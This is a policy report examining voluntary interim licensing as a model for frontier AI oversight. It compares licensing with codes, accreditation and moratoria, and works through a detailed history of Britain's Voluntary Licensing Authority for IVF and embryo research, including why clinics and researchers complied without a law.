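# Voluntary interim licensing as a bridge to statutory oversight of frontier AI

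## What voluntary licensing is and how it differs from other forms of self-regulation

Voluntary licensing is a form of self-regulation in which people who want to carry on an activity first ask permission from a body that has no legal power to stop them, and agree beforehand to abide by its decision. It suits cases where a technology is already in use, a law on it is years away, and somebody has to decide in the meantime what people may do with it.

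British fertility medicine had no statutory licensing authority for twelve years after the birth of Louise Brown in July 1978. She was the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of an egg outside the body. Some people were proud and others uneasy about a science that seemed out of control, according to *IVF is 40*, a retrospective by the current British fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. A committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock began work in 1982 and recommended a statutory licensing authority in 1984, but Parliament did not create one until November 1990. In the meantime, from 1985, clinics and laboratories applied for licences to the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA), which two medical bodies had founded "as an interim measure", according to the AIM25 archive catalogue entry *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG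 Voluntary Licensing Authority*.

### The four elements of a licence

The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies work, defines "licence" broadly, covering everything from permits and certificates to registration and membership. The Act also has a more useful definition of *licensing*, which lists what an agency can do with a licence: grant, deny, suspend or revoke it, or attach conditions to it. Four elements of licensing follow from that list, with one addition.

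1. **An application before the act.** The practitioner (a clinic, a laboratory, a drug company, an AI developer) asks first and waits for the answer.
2. **Published conditions.** Anyone can read in advance what a licence holder must do.
3. **A decision that can be a refusal.**
4. **Withdrawal for breach.** The body can take its approval back from a holder who breaks the conditions.

Publication is the addition. Without it neither the applicant nor the public can tell a reasoned refusal from a whim.

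All four appear in the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. An applicant names the person who will supervise the work, and a licence committee must be satisfied with that person's character and qualifications and with the premises, which are normally inspected first. Before the committee can grant a licence, the applicant must acknowledge in writing the licence conditions, which include keeping records and letting inspectors in. Other sections cover refusal, revocation and appeals to the courts.

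A voluntary licence can copy nearly all of this procedure, but not the statutory ban behind it. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary and judicially reviewable permission, authorised by statute, to do something that statute would otherwise prohibit. The 1990 Act prohibits anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence, so an applicant who is refused one remains under that prohibition. When the VLA turned down a clinic, the clinic's legal position did not change, so any pressure on it to comply had to come from something other than the licence.

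Biber and Ruhl also distinguish specific permits, where an activity is forbidden until the agency approves it, from general permits, where it is allowed until the agency withdraws approval. Under one lenient form of general permit, practitioners only have to give notice and can then start work unless the agency intervenes. Voluntary licensing as defined here follows the specific permit model. A notice-only scheme is weaker because it treats silence as approval.

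### What "voluntary" and "interim" mean

*Voluntary* means that practitioners have no legal duty to apply. *Interim* means that the arrangement is supposed to end when a law takes effect. A scheme can be either one without the other, though people often conflate them.

The VLA was both, and the regulator that replaced it is neither. For a scheme that is voluntary without being interim, there is the consultation that the US Food and Drug Administration offers to developers of genetically engineered crops. The agency completed its first such consultation in 1994, as FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* records, and the programme is still running more than thirty years later with no successor law in view. The reverse combination is a binding rule with a time limit. A draft bill by two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state AI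 laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such a rule would bind everyone it covered for as long as it lasted. (An end date is still no guarantee that another law will follow.)

A government that wants a temporary licensing scheme does not have to make it voluntary. Calling a voluntary scheme "interim" only states an intention to replace it with legislation, and nobody can enforce that intention if the legislation never passes.

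### Codes, accreditation, moratoria and commitments

In *Self-Regulation*, the legal scholar Ogus (1997) classifies such arrangements by their independence from government and their legal force. Voluntary licensing has little legal force, since breaking a rule brings ostracism or some other non-legal penalty. Its independence from government varies, and a body without legal powers can still be close to the state. The VLA, for example, was funded from the Medical Research Council's government grant, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1985).

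A *code of practice* is a set of rules that practitioners choose whether to follow, and nobody decides whether a case may go ahead before the work starts. The 1990 Act provides for a code of practice in one section and for licences in a dozen others, which suggests that its drafters saw them as different tools.

*Accreditation* is the form of self-regulation most similar to voluntary licensing. An outside body checks an organisation against a standard and vouches for it, and may reject applicants or remove them later. Unlike licensing, accreditation does not require organisations to wait for approval before starting the activity. Ogus gives the example of banks that choose to join private certifying agencies; a bank that does not join can still operate. But if everyone in a field comes to regard the certificate as a requirement for starting, the accreditor has effectively become a licensing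 body.

Under a *moratorium*, everyone stops, and no one reviews individual cases. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the hazards. Even a careful laboratory had nowhere to apply for an exception.

A *public commitment* is a promise that a practitioner makes about its own conduct. In July 2023, for example, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. A company usually decides for itself whether it has kept such a promise.

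A *statutory licence* has the same four elements, backed by a legal prohibition. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI, uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that bar a firm from selling a product until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. American regulators treat new drugs and new aircraft types this way. For AI, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and before it opens access to the model over the internet.

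Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared several of these tools for AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They expected voluntary certification to be insufficient on its own, and they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They also argued that self-regulation could build the organisations and standards that a later legal regime would need, which is the main argument for a voluntary stage. The historical cases are a way to test that argument.

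Whoever grants licences can keep competitors out, a danger that codes and commitments mostly lack. The research Ogus surveyed found strong evidence that self-regulated licensing raised incomes among lawyers, dentists, sellers of eyeglasses and dry cleaners, with less conclusive results for architects. Most of those bodies could exclude people by law, so the effect should be smaller where outsiders can operate without a licence. It is still a good reason to ask who sits on a voluntary licensing body. Under the 1990 Act, every licence committee must include at least one person who neither holds authority under a licence nor stands to gain it from a pending application.

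### Two hard cases

A licensing body must be able to refuse an applicant, and the applicant must then stop. A record with no refusals is weak evidence either way, because weak applicants may have dropped out early, or the staff may have sent proposals back until they were good enough.

The FDA's crop consultation fails this test. A developer may meet the agency early on, and later submits a summary of its own safety assessment. Agency staff look for problems such as a new toxin or allergen, and work with the developer to get the information needed to resolve any they find. At the end, the agency writes that it has "no further questions at this time" (quoted by the seed industry's trade association, ASTA, 2026) and that the developer remains responsible for the safety of the food. The procedure the FDA describes has no step at which it refuses, and the closing letter does not grant permission.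 Developers still use the programme routinely, and they have reason to take it seriously because, by ASTA's account, the staff consider whether an unresolved safety issue would warrant action. The programme is a consultation with a statutory backstop (a legal power held in reserve) rather than a licensing scheme, though it may protect the public as well as many licensing schemes do.

The other hard case is a scheme that nobody is legally required to join but that is a condition of public funding. A university laboratory that depends on grants has little real choice about joining, while a privately funded clinic can ignore the scheme. The definition above makes the scheme voluntary for both, and one could fairly object that the laboratory isn't free to choose just because the law doesn't require it to join.

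The objection is right about the laboratory's position, but a broader definition would do more harm than good. If any serious pressure made a scheme compulsory, "voluntary" would apply only to schemes that people had no particular reason to obey, and the definition would obscure the question of why practitioners comply. It is better to use "voluntary" to mean that there is no legal duty to take part, and to record separately what a practitioner loses by staying out.

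The distinction already matters for AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), invites developers to give the government early access to certain models and disclaims any mandatory licensing. However, TechTarget doubted that early access would be voluntary in practice for firms seeking federal contracts, and *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) says the arrangement could become "de facto compliance expectations".

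### Frontier AI and the pace of legislation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is meant to shift, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. It also includes specialised models, and the agents and robots that developers build on top of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise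 for a regulator to use. Any licensing body would need a more precise one, since its first published condition must specify which models need a licence.

Passing a law takes longer than training a frontier model because so many people have to agree. In Britain, the Warnock committee needed two years to report, the government took until 1987 to publish its plans, and the Act followed three years later. In the United States, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Training a frontier model, by contrast, can take several months. Anderljung and colleagues noted that rivals commonly matched or improved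 on a newly announced result within one to two years, and that DeepMind had a stronger language model than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 appeared.

Legislatures can move fast after a disaster. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 without testing it for toxicity. The medicine killed more than a hundred people, and Congress passed a drug safety law the next year. Many members had already favoured such a law for some time.

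On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. None of the three is law. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so interim arrangements are forming whether or not anyone planned them as a bridge to a statute.

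### What to ask of the historical cases

Britain's embryo authority is one of several voluntary schemes that came before a law or served in place of one. Each is useful as a precedent for AI only if we can answer four questions about it.

Practitioners may have complied because they feared a harsher law, needed a funder's approval, or cared what their colleagues thought. AI developers may not feel all of these pressures equally. The first explanation has some support outside medicine. In the studies of advertising and commodity exchanges that Ogus reviewed, self-regulators began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they thought public agencies were about to step in.

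A voluntary scheme that almost everyone joins can still fail if the few who stay out are doing the most dangerous work.

Statutes have sometimes followed voluntary schemes. But a voluntary scheme can also calm the public and politicians enough that no law passes, an effect called pre-emption by self-regulation in this report.

A voluntary scheme's influence on later law is easy to overstate. A statute may resemble the scheme because legislators learned from it, or because both drew on the same older plan. Warnock's committee had recommended a statutory licensing authority in 1984, the year before the VLA opened, so the likeness between the VLA and its successor is weak evidence that one shaped the other. Judging the VLA's influence requires looking at which particular rules passed from it to its successor.

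## How the British embryo research authority worked without legal powers

The Voluntary Licensing Authority came out of the Warnock inquiry, which was set up to advise on the moral, legal and social questions raised by IVF. The inquiry committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and 695 letters and submissions from the public (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*). In July 1984 it recommended a statutory authority to license both clinics that offered infertility treatment and researchers who worked with human eggs, sperm or embryos.

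Three members of the Warnock committee refused to endorse its recommendations on research, and Parliament was closer to their view than to the majority's. Most of the peers who spoke in the Lords on 31 October 1984 firmly opposed embryo research, as did most of the MPs who spoke on 23 November.

The plan for a voluntary body was under discussion within days of the Lords debate. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reproduces a hurried memo written that week by Joan Box of the Medical Research Council (MRC), the public body that funds much of British medical research. (PGD, preimplantation genetic diagnosis, is the testing of an IVF embryo before transfer to the womb.) She reported that an MRC advisory group under a Professor Dawes had already drafted a reply to Warnock. It proposed "voluntary interim licensing arrangements",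 which the MRC would set up jointly with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the specialists' professional body. The college's president, Professor Macnaughton, was worried by what he had heard in the Lords and also wanted a joint initiative. Box had also heard that Norman Fowler, the cabinet minister responsible for health, feared pressure for a moratorium and was about to ask both bodies to regulate themselves urgently.

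Fowler's part in this rests on hearsay, whereas the profession's plan was already on paper. The scheme therefore looks like the profession's own idea, which a minister was glad to encourage. (Johnson was one of the Cambridge scientists who campaigned for embryo research at the time, so he is a participant as well as a historian.)

By 7 November the head of the MRC, Sir James Gowans, was taking the discussions forward. In December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban most embryo research. The government left the matter to the profession. When an MP asked Margaret Thatcher on 26 March 1985 to open talks on a new code for biomedical research, she replied that the scientific and professional organisations should keep their own guidelines relevant, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. Less than a week later the VLA had a full list of members.

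### Dates and names

Sources give different dates for the VLA's founding. AIM25 dates it to March 1985, which fits the list of members that a minister read into the record on 1 April. In February 1988 the health minister, Tony Newton, told the Commons that the two sponsors had set it up "two and a half years ago", according to Hansard (1988). That would mean the summer of 1985, which is too late, so Newton was probably speaking loosely. The sponsors probably agreed on the idea over the winter and founded the body in March.

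The Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) was renamed the Interim Licensing Authority sometime between February 1988, when Newton still used the old name, and the printing of its research survey in 1989. The survey, *IVF research in the UK*, has the new name on its cover, and ministers were using that name by December 1989. An MP, Harriet Harman, said "voluntary licensing authority" as late as October 1989, presumably out of habit. Both names refer to the same body, which this report calls the VLA throughout. The survey can give the impression that there were two bodies because it uses the new name for licences going back to 1985.

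The VLA's members wanted it to be an interim body. When the government consulted on legislation, 70 per cent of respondents, including the VLA, favoured a statutory licensing authority. The new statutory regulator took over on 1 August 1991.

### Members, staff and money

The list that the minister gave in April 1985, in Hansard, has thirteen names.

| Chosen by | Members |
|---|---|
| Chair (no nominating body given) | Dame Mary Donaldson |
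| MRC | Anne McLaren, embryologist; Sir Douglas Black, physician and former chief scientist at the health department; G. S. Dawes, medical researcher; Dame Cicely Saunders, founder of St Christopher's Hospice |
| RCOG | M. C. Macnaughton, R. W. Shaw, J. D. O. Loudon and W. Thompson, all obstetricians or gynaecologists |
| MRC and RCOG together | Penelope Leach, social psychologist and writer; G. R. Dunstan, theologian; Sir Cecil Clothier, lawyer and former ombudsman; Susan Hampshire, actress |

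Five of the authority's thirteen members, the chair and the four joint nominees, were lay in the sense that they were neither doctors nor laboratory scientists. The government's 1987 plan for a statutory successor called for at least half of the members to be lay.

Who chose the VLA's members matters more than how many of them were lay. The two sponsors nominated everyone except, possibly, the chair, and both wanted embryo research to continue. Some of the people lobbying Parliament not to ban the research also helped decide, through the VLA, which of it could go ahead. Theodosiou and Johnson name Macnaughton and McLaren among the scientists lobbying in early 1985. The MRC also assigned one of its officials, Keith Gibson, to help the lobbyists, and the VLA's secretary was a K. I. Gibson from MRC headquarters.

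The practical case for the arrangement was that few people in Britain understood the science well enough to judge a proposal. McLaren had been the only embryologist on Warnock's committee. A body without legal powers also needs members whom practitioners respect. But MPs who distrusted embryo researchers had no reason to trust this body more. In the 1988 debate, one backbencher asked for an assurance that the future statutory authority would be impartial and not weighted for or against research.

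The VLA was cheap to run, costing £82,000 in 1985–86 and an estimated £79,000 in 1986–87, according to Hansard (1986). With about 25 IVF clinics in the country, the first year's cost was roughly £3,300 per clinic. The MRC paid from its grant and housed the authority at its premises in Park Crescent, London. The RCOG had agreed to pay a share, but as of April 1986 the two sponsors had not settled how much.

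In 1986 the Department of Health had merely "noted with interest" the VLA's first annual report, as a minister put it in Hansard (1986). By January 1990 the department was helping to fund the authority, as Baroness Hooper, a health minister, told the Lords in Hansard (1990). The ministers' answers mention no licence fees, whereas the government expected fees to cover a large part of the statutory successor's costs. Charging for licences gives practitioners a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so it probably helped that the sponsors paid.

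### What the guidelines required

Researchers applying for a licence had to explain why they could not get the information by studying other species. The research also needed a clinical purpose, such as treating infertility, diagnosing genetic disorders or improving contraception. *Species Choice and Model Use*, a history of research on human development, quotes these requirements from Gunning and English's *Human In Vitro Fertilization* (1993), which draws on the records of the MRC and the VLA.

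The first requirement made applicants explain why animal research was not enough. Researchers were already handing out factsheets that explained this: human reproductive systems are very different, people suffer from different genetic diseases, and repeated miscarriage is more common in humans. The requirement of a clinical purpose formally ruled out research done purely from curiosity. But infertility, inherited disease and contraception cover most of what an embryologist might want to study, so a competent applicant could probably meet this requirement without changing the experiment.

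The VLA left much of the detail to the local ethics committees that reviewed research on patients in hospitals and universities. It meant its guidelines to be a basis on which those committees could agree their own "house rules". The Spectator (1986), a magazine that opposed embryo research, quoted that phrase from the VLA's first report and took it as a sign of weakness. Its editorial argued that the authority would stop only experiments that scientists were not ready to do, or ones that would cause a scandal, such as implanting a human embryo in a sheep.

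That charge has some merit. Hansard records that during the passage of the 1990 Act, an MP told the Commons that a researcher could lawfully try to clone a human being or cross one with an animal. The MP said that only scientists' sense of responsibility and their voluntary adherence to the authority's guidelines prevented this. Few British embryologists wanted to do either, so the guidelines had little to prevent. But the authority's thirteen members had other jobs and could not have supervised every laboratory from London. Local committees were on site, and the guidelines at least gave them a common starting point. The authority also kept in touch with them, for instance by holding a meeting for centres and ethics committees in February 1990.

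### The 14-day limit

The VLA's best-known rule, adopted from Warnock's committee, prohibited keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation.

Some witnesses thought that an embryo deserved full protection from fertilisation onwards, while others thought that research should be allowed for as long as it was technically possible. The committee wanted a compromise, so it considered several cut-offs for research, including day 5, roughly when an embryo in the body begins to implant in the womb, and day 11, when implantation ends.

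McLaren proposed day 14. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, which Cavaliere describes as a precursor of the brain and spinal cord. The embryo's cells then begin to sort themselves into the three layers from which the body develops. Until the streak appears, one embryo can still split into twins or two can fuse into one, so nobody can say whether an embryo will become one person, two people or part of one. McLaren said that if she had to pick the stage at which she began being herself, "it would have to be here".

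Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary because they saw no moral difference between an embryo of 13 days and one of 15. Opponents of research wanted a complete ban, while some supporters wanted no limit at all. Sir Bernard Braine, an MP who opposed the research, told the Commons in 1988 that Warnock had once defended the number by saying it would do for a start. Braine took this to mean that the limit would rise.

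The 14-day limit suited a body with few staff because it was easy to check. Both sides were right that nothing changes overnight on day 14, but a rule can draw an arbitrary line and still be a good rule. A laboratory can record when it fertilised an egg and when it stopped growing the embryo, and a visitor can count the days between them without being an embryologist or holding any view on when life begins. If the rule had told laboratories to stop when the primitive streak appeared, someone would have had to examine each embryo under a microscope, and experts could have disagreed about what they saw. If it had told them only to treat embryos with respect, every inspection could have become an argument about ethics. Counting days avoids both problems, provided that the laboratory keeps honest records. McLaren's case for the limit was biological, and ease of checking was an added benefit.

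The 14-day limit also placed no burden on researchers. Scientists could keep human embryos alive for only about a week until 2016, when two research groups reached 12 to 13 days. The VLA was therefore forbidding something that no laboratory in Britain could do, so universal compliance is poor evidence of its authority. Compliance with a rule that burdened researchers would be better evidence.

The limit brought a dispute over words. Supporters of the research began calling the embryo a "pre-embryo" until the primitive streak appeared, and the VLA's first report used the term. McLaren argued in a letter to *Nature* that embryologists had traditionally reserved "embryo" for the later stage, and that she had been wrong not to insist on this in Warnock's committee. The Spectator called the word thoroughly dishonest because it disguised the continuity of human life from conception. The dispute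 did not change what a licence allowed, but it made the VLA look like a party to the debate.

### From application to licence

In 1984 Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt at Cambridge began a five-year programme of research on human and animal embryos, funded by the Medical Research Council (MRC). Marilyn Monk, at an MRC unit in London, learned to test cells taken from a mouse embryo for an enzyme. People with Lesch-Nyhan disease, a rare and serious inherited disorder, lack a working version of that enzyme. The Cambridge group then adapted the test for human embryos. The following example applies the Voluntary Licensing Authority's rules to this project to illustrate how the procedure worked. It is not an account of the project's actual file.

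The local ethics committee had to approve the research before it started, and the patients involved had to give informed consent. These were general rules for medical research in Britain and did not depend on the VLA.

The group also applied to the VLA with a specific research proposal. It had a strong case for using human embryos instead of animals, because Monk had already shown that the method worked in mice and only human embryos could show whether it worked in people. A test for a serious genetic disease was the kind of clinical aim that the guidelines required. The researchers were taking cells from embryos in the first few days of growth, which was within the 14-day limit.

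Members of the authority then normally visited the applicant before deciding whether to grant the licence. In this case the MRC would have been paying for the research, helping to pay for the licensing body and employing its secretary. There is no evidence that this influenced any decision, but a statutory regulator with a similar conflict of interest would have had to explain it. Two boxes of the authority's papers from 1985 and 1986 survive in the RCOG's archive, including completed applications and copies of the visit reports.

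Each research licence covered a named project, so a laboratory could not treat a licence for one study as permission for the next. In Hansard (1989), a minister described the authority as approving centres to provide IVF, "to conduct specific research projects, or both". AIM25's outline of the procedure gives no expiry date for licences and no step for renewing them. This gap in what is known about the scheme matters because a licensing body can most easily tighten its conditions at renewal.

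Even if the Cambridge test worked, doctors could not transfer the embryos used to develop it, because Warnock's report had said that no embryo used for research should be placed in a woman's womb. Offering the test to patients counted as treatment, so a centre needed a treatment licence to do it.

Clinics went through the same process of application, visit and decision. The VLA may have mattered more to them than to laboratories. By 1990 the medical profession no longer regarded IVF as experimental, according to Baroness Hooper in Hansard (1990). A clinic that only treated patients was therefore not doing research that an ethics committee had to approve in advance.

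### Annual reports and caseload

The VLA published its first annual report, which ran to 42 pages, in April 1986. The reports described the approved centres and gave data on their work, and ministers put copies in the parliamentary library. They became the state's main source on the subject. When a peer asked in January 1990 how many British laboratories were fertilising human eggs, Baroness Hooper answered that the government had no central figure and referred him to the authority's reports. The reports covered only approved centres, so the government could not learn from them how many others there were.

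The number of centres roughly doubled in five years.

| | 1986 report | 1991 report |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | 25 clinics carrying out IVF | 50 licensed treatment centres |
| Breakdown | 10 also did research on embryos, 15 did not | 28 private, 19 partly supported by the National Health Service (NHS), 3 wholly NHS |

The 1986 figures come from The Spectator's account of the first report, and the 1991 figures come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1991). The earlier figures count clinics at work and the later ones count licences, but the increase is too large to be explained by that difference. Going by the first report, research was the smaller part of the work, although it caused nearly all of the controversy. The authority's survey of the research it had licensed between 1985 and 1989 was only 16 pages long.

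The VLA began under the MRC, which could withhold grants from a university laboratory. But by 1991 more than half of the centres the VLA licensed were wholly private and did not depend on public money.

The VLA's reports left out the success rates of individual clinics. Clinics gave the authority these figures in confidence, so patients could not ask it how well a particular clinic did. The national figures were available, and they showed that IVF led to 956 live births in 1988, with an average live birth rate of 9.1 per cent across all centres. With an average that low, the difference between a good clinic and a bad one could have mattered a great deal to a couple paying for treatment. The VLA could not compel clinics to hand over their data, so it may have had to keep the figures confidential to get them at all.

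The national register of IVF treatment was just as makeshift. The MRC had run it as a research project. In February 1989 the government's statistical office asked the Department of Health for money to continue it, but received no offer until October, according to Hansard (1990).

### The VLA against the four elements of a licence

The VLA normally expected applications before the work began. In its first year, though, applicants were asking permission to continue, because British clinics had been offering IVF for some time by 1985 and the Cambridge programme was already under way. Any licensing scheme for a technology already in use will start this way. This is awkward because it is much harder to refuse a clinic with patients in the middle of treatment than one that has yet to open.

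The authority also published its conditions, which a hostile magazine quoted and attacked. They set a precise 14-day limit but were much vaguer about what counted as a good enough reason to use human embryos.

The authority could reject applications. The RCOG's archive has a 1999 agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications, which implies that some were rejected. Historians have therefore lost much of the best evidence on how strict the VLA was. The surviving applications all succeeded, so anyone relying on them alone would conclude that the authority approved everything.

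Withdrawing licences was the VLA's weakest point. MPs assumed that it could do so, as when Harman asked in October 1989 which clinics had lost their licences or had them suspended, and why (Hansard, 1989). But it is unclear whether losing a licence would have stopped a clinic. Jo Richardson, an MP who supported embryo research and had welcomed the VLA, told the Commons in 1988 that its record showed the medical profession could not impose objective controls on some of its members. *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, Montgomery's legal commentary on the 1990 Act, also refers to the VLA's difficulties with practitioners who were confident enough of being right to disregard their peers.

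## Why clinics and researchers complied without a law

On 23 April 1990, while MPs were deciding whether the coming Act should permit embryo research, the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told them that the problem with the existing position was "the fact that there is no law on the subject" (Hansard). Researchers could legally do anything they wished with human embryos, and Clarke credited their restraint to a sense of responsibility and voluntary adherence to the VLA's guidelines.

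Clarke had little basis for knowing this. In April 1985, as minister for health, he had told Parliament that the government lacked the detailed information to say who held embryos for purposes that a proposed ban would forbid (Hansard, 1985). Five years later, the government still had no count of the laboratories fertilising human eggs.

Complying without a law means following a rule that no court would enforce, at least partly because it is the rule. Behaviour that only happens to match the rule, such as keeping to the 14-day limit when no laboratory could reach it, does not count.

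Several pressures could have made British practitioners comply between 1985 and 1990. They may have feared a ban, depended on public grants, or worried about their standing and professional discipline. Ethics committees, journals, referrals and publicity could also have influenced them, and many may have agreed with the rules. Because these pressures mostly encouraged compliance, their effects are hard to separate, but they did not affect laboratories and private clinics equally.

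### The Powell Bill

Fear of a ban is the best documented of these pressures, and it arose before the best-known attempt to pass one. On 13 November 1984, two weeks after the hostile Lords debate on the Warnock report, the heads of the MRC and the RCOG met two senior scientists and agreed to recommend a voluntary authority, according to papers cited by Theodosiou and Johnson. Ten days later, Norman Fowler told the Commons that ministers would have to consider interim arrangements whatever happened about legislation (Hansard, 1984).

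Enoch Powell presented his Unborn Children (Protection) Bill on 5 December, with sponsors from several parties (Hansard, 1984). The Bill therefore came too late to explain why the VLA's sponsors wanted it, but it helps explain why practitioners complied with the VLA.

The Bill would have made it a crime to fertilise a human egg outside the body, or to possess an embryo produced that way, without authority from the Secretary of State, who could give it only to enable a named woman to bear a child. Two doctors would have had to apply, and approval was meant to be automatic. The approval would specify who could carry out the procedure, where, and who could hold the embryos. It would last four months, or six with an extension. All research that used up embryos, even at the earliest stage, would have become illegal.

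Powell told MPs that he had first wanted a nominal penalty, but had accepted advice that such a serious offence needed a heavier one (Hansard, 1985). When the Bill returned to the Commons in May, one MP warned that its offences could lead to imprisonment and ruined careers (Hansard, 1985).

Powell asked MPs to assume that embryo research would produce beneficial knowledge and to forbid it anyway, because he thought the moral harm was too great. He also resented the suggestion that Parliament might leave such decisions to "a body of persons, however eminent or distinguished". Clinics and researchers could not have satisfied that objection by behaving well under a licensing body.

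His opponents replied that IVF had come from research on embryos. One MP reported that Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, who had pioneered the technique, said they could not have developed it under such a law. Another, who sat on the MRC, said scientists wanted licences and inspection, and that a ban might drive the work underground into private clinics.

Supporters of the Bill could cite petitions with two million signatures, collected in less than two months, and a MORI poll in which 85 per cent of respondents wanted a ban on embryo experiments. On 15 February 1985 the Commons approved the Bill's general principle at second reading by 238 votes to 66.

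A private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces without government backing, gets only a few Fridays for debate, so its opponents can defeat it by talking until the time runs out. After the committee stage in March, the Bill returned to the full House on 3 May. Leo Abse, an opponent, moved to insert the word "knowingly" into the first clause and discussed the criminal law at length. A friend pointed out that Abse had already spoken for 117 minutes that day. Powell accepted that a person should be guilty of possessing an embryo only if they knew what they were doing, but the House did not finish this stage of the Bill.

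The Bill had one more chance when Andrew Bowden, a supporter, won first place in a ballot for backbenchers' motions and used it to ask the House to sit for as long as the Bill needed. On 7 June other business came first, including a debate of more than 25,000 words in Hansard (1985) about calling a by-election in Brecon and Radnor. MPs then presented petitions against the Bill.

MPs reached Bowden's motion at 2.15 pm, with fifteen minutes left. Michael Foot, a former Labour leader, argued that unlimited sittings would wreck the system for all private members' bills, and that the government should legislate after consulting the medical authorities. He was still speaking when time ran out (Hansard, 1985).

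### A shared reason to behave

The Bill ran out of time without losing a vote on its principle, so its supporters could try again. Researchers could not count on ministers to block another attempt. Most of the Cabinet abstained on the second reading, Clarke voted against, and the Leader of the House and the government's chief whip voted in favour, according to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985). In a *Reply* to constituents, Thatcher (1985) described the government as neutral and said it aimed to introduce its own legislation later.

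Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative MP, took up the cause with another bill in October 1986 and told the Commons there was still a huge majority for protecting embryos (Hansard). In December 1988 another backbencher's motion cited "substantial and sustained majorities" for Powell's measure in successive sessions (Hansard, 1988). For most of the VLA's existence, practitioners therefore had reason to expect a ban.

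The threat is easy to exaggerate. The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* inferred from earlier votes that four in five MPs wanted full protection for the embryo. About that share of those voting backed Powell in 1985, but fewer than half of the 650 MPs voted.

Public opinion could also change. In a Marplan poll of April 1985, support for the research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when people were asked to suppose that it would help to eliminate genetic disease. This mattered for compliance because the threat of a ban gave scientists a reason to behave well only if doing so could make a ban less likely. Powell would have voted for a ban however carefully they worked, but a scandal might have swayed an undecided MP.

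A ban would have ended the work of careful and careless researchers alike, so each research group had a reason to care how the others behaved. Peter Braude, one of the Cambridge researchers, said in a talk reported by the Progress Educational Trust that the MRC was funding two embryo research programmes that Powell's Bill would have made illegal.

Clinics that only treated patients had less at stake. They would have faced new paperwork and the risk of prosecution for mistakes, but Powell meant to let them continue. Most of the clinics in the VLA's first report only treated patients.

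Some evidence suggests that the prospect of a law restrained research even before the VLA opened. A petition presented in June 1985 said that British embryo research had been held back for two years by the Warnock committee's deliberations and "in anticipation of controlling legislation" (Hansard, 1985). But the petitioners opposed Powell's Bill and wanted scientists to look patient and responsible. The papers that Theodosiou and Johnson collected are better evidence that people feared a ban, but only among the profession's leaders and the scientists who lobbied Parliament. They do not show any clinic changing how it treated a patient because of that fear.

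### Grants, colleagues and publicity

University laboratories depended on public grants, which gave the MRC a strong hold over them. The MRC co-sponsored the VLA, so a researcher who ignored the VLA would have been defying their own funder. MRC-funded scientists also had rules to follow before the VLA existed, because the council had published a policy statement on embryo research in 1982 and revised it in January 1985. Theodosiou and Johnson worked from the MRC's own files and mention no grant that it withdrew over a breach, so there is evidence that the council had this power but not that it used it.

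That power did not extend to people who could find money elsewhere. In 1971 the MRC rejected Edwards and Steptoe's application for long-term support. They carried on, and Louise Brown was born in 1978.

*Professional standing* should have mattered to nearly every doctor in the field, since the RCOG was the other sponsor. Lord Skelmersdale, a government minister, described the VLA's work as "a form of professional self-regulation" (Hansard, 1988). Doctors could in principle lose their right to practise for serious misconduct, but Theodosiou and Johnson's history records no disciplinary case over the VLA's guidelines. The real penalty was probably disapproval from colleagues, which would have worked only on doctors who cared about it.

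Ethics committees had more direct control over research, because hospitals could bar unapproved work from their premises, but they had less control over clinics that only treated patients.

Journals could have refused to publish unlicensed work, which would have mattered a great deal to scientists but very little to private clinics. There is no good evidence that British researchers faced such a rule in these years. The best-documented intervention by a journal was a March 1985 editorial in *Nature*, which advised embryologists that they could help defeat Powell's Bill by publishing their research proposals.

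Publicity gave clinics a modest reason to apply. The VLA's annual reports named the centres it had approved, so a family doctor could check the list before referring a couple, though it is unclear whether doctors did. Even an unlicensed clinic that lost some referrals was unlikely to run short of patients. The VLA estimated that one couple in eight was infertile, and ministers acknowledged that demand for the new treatments was rising.

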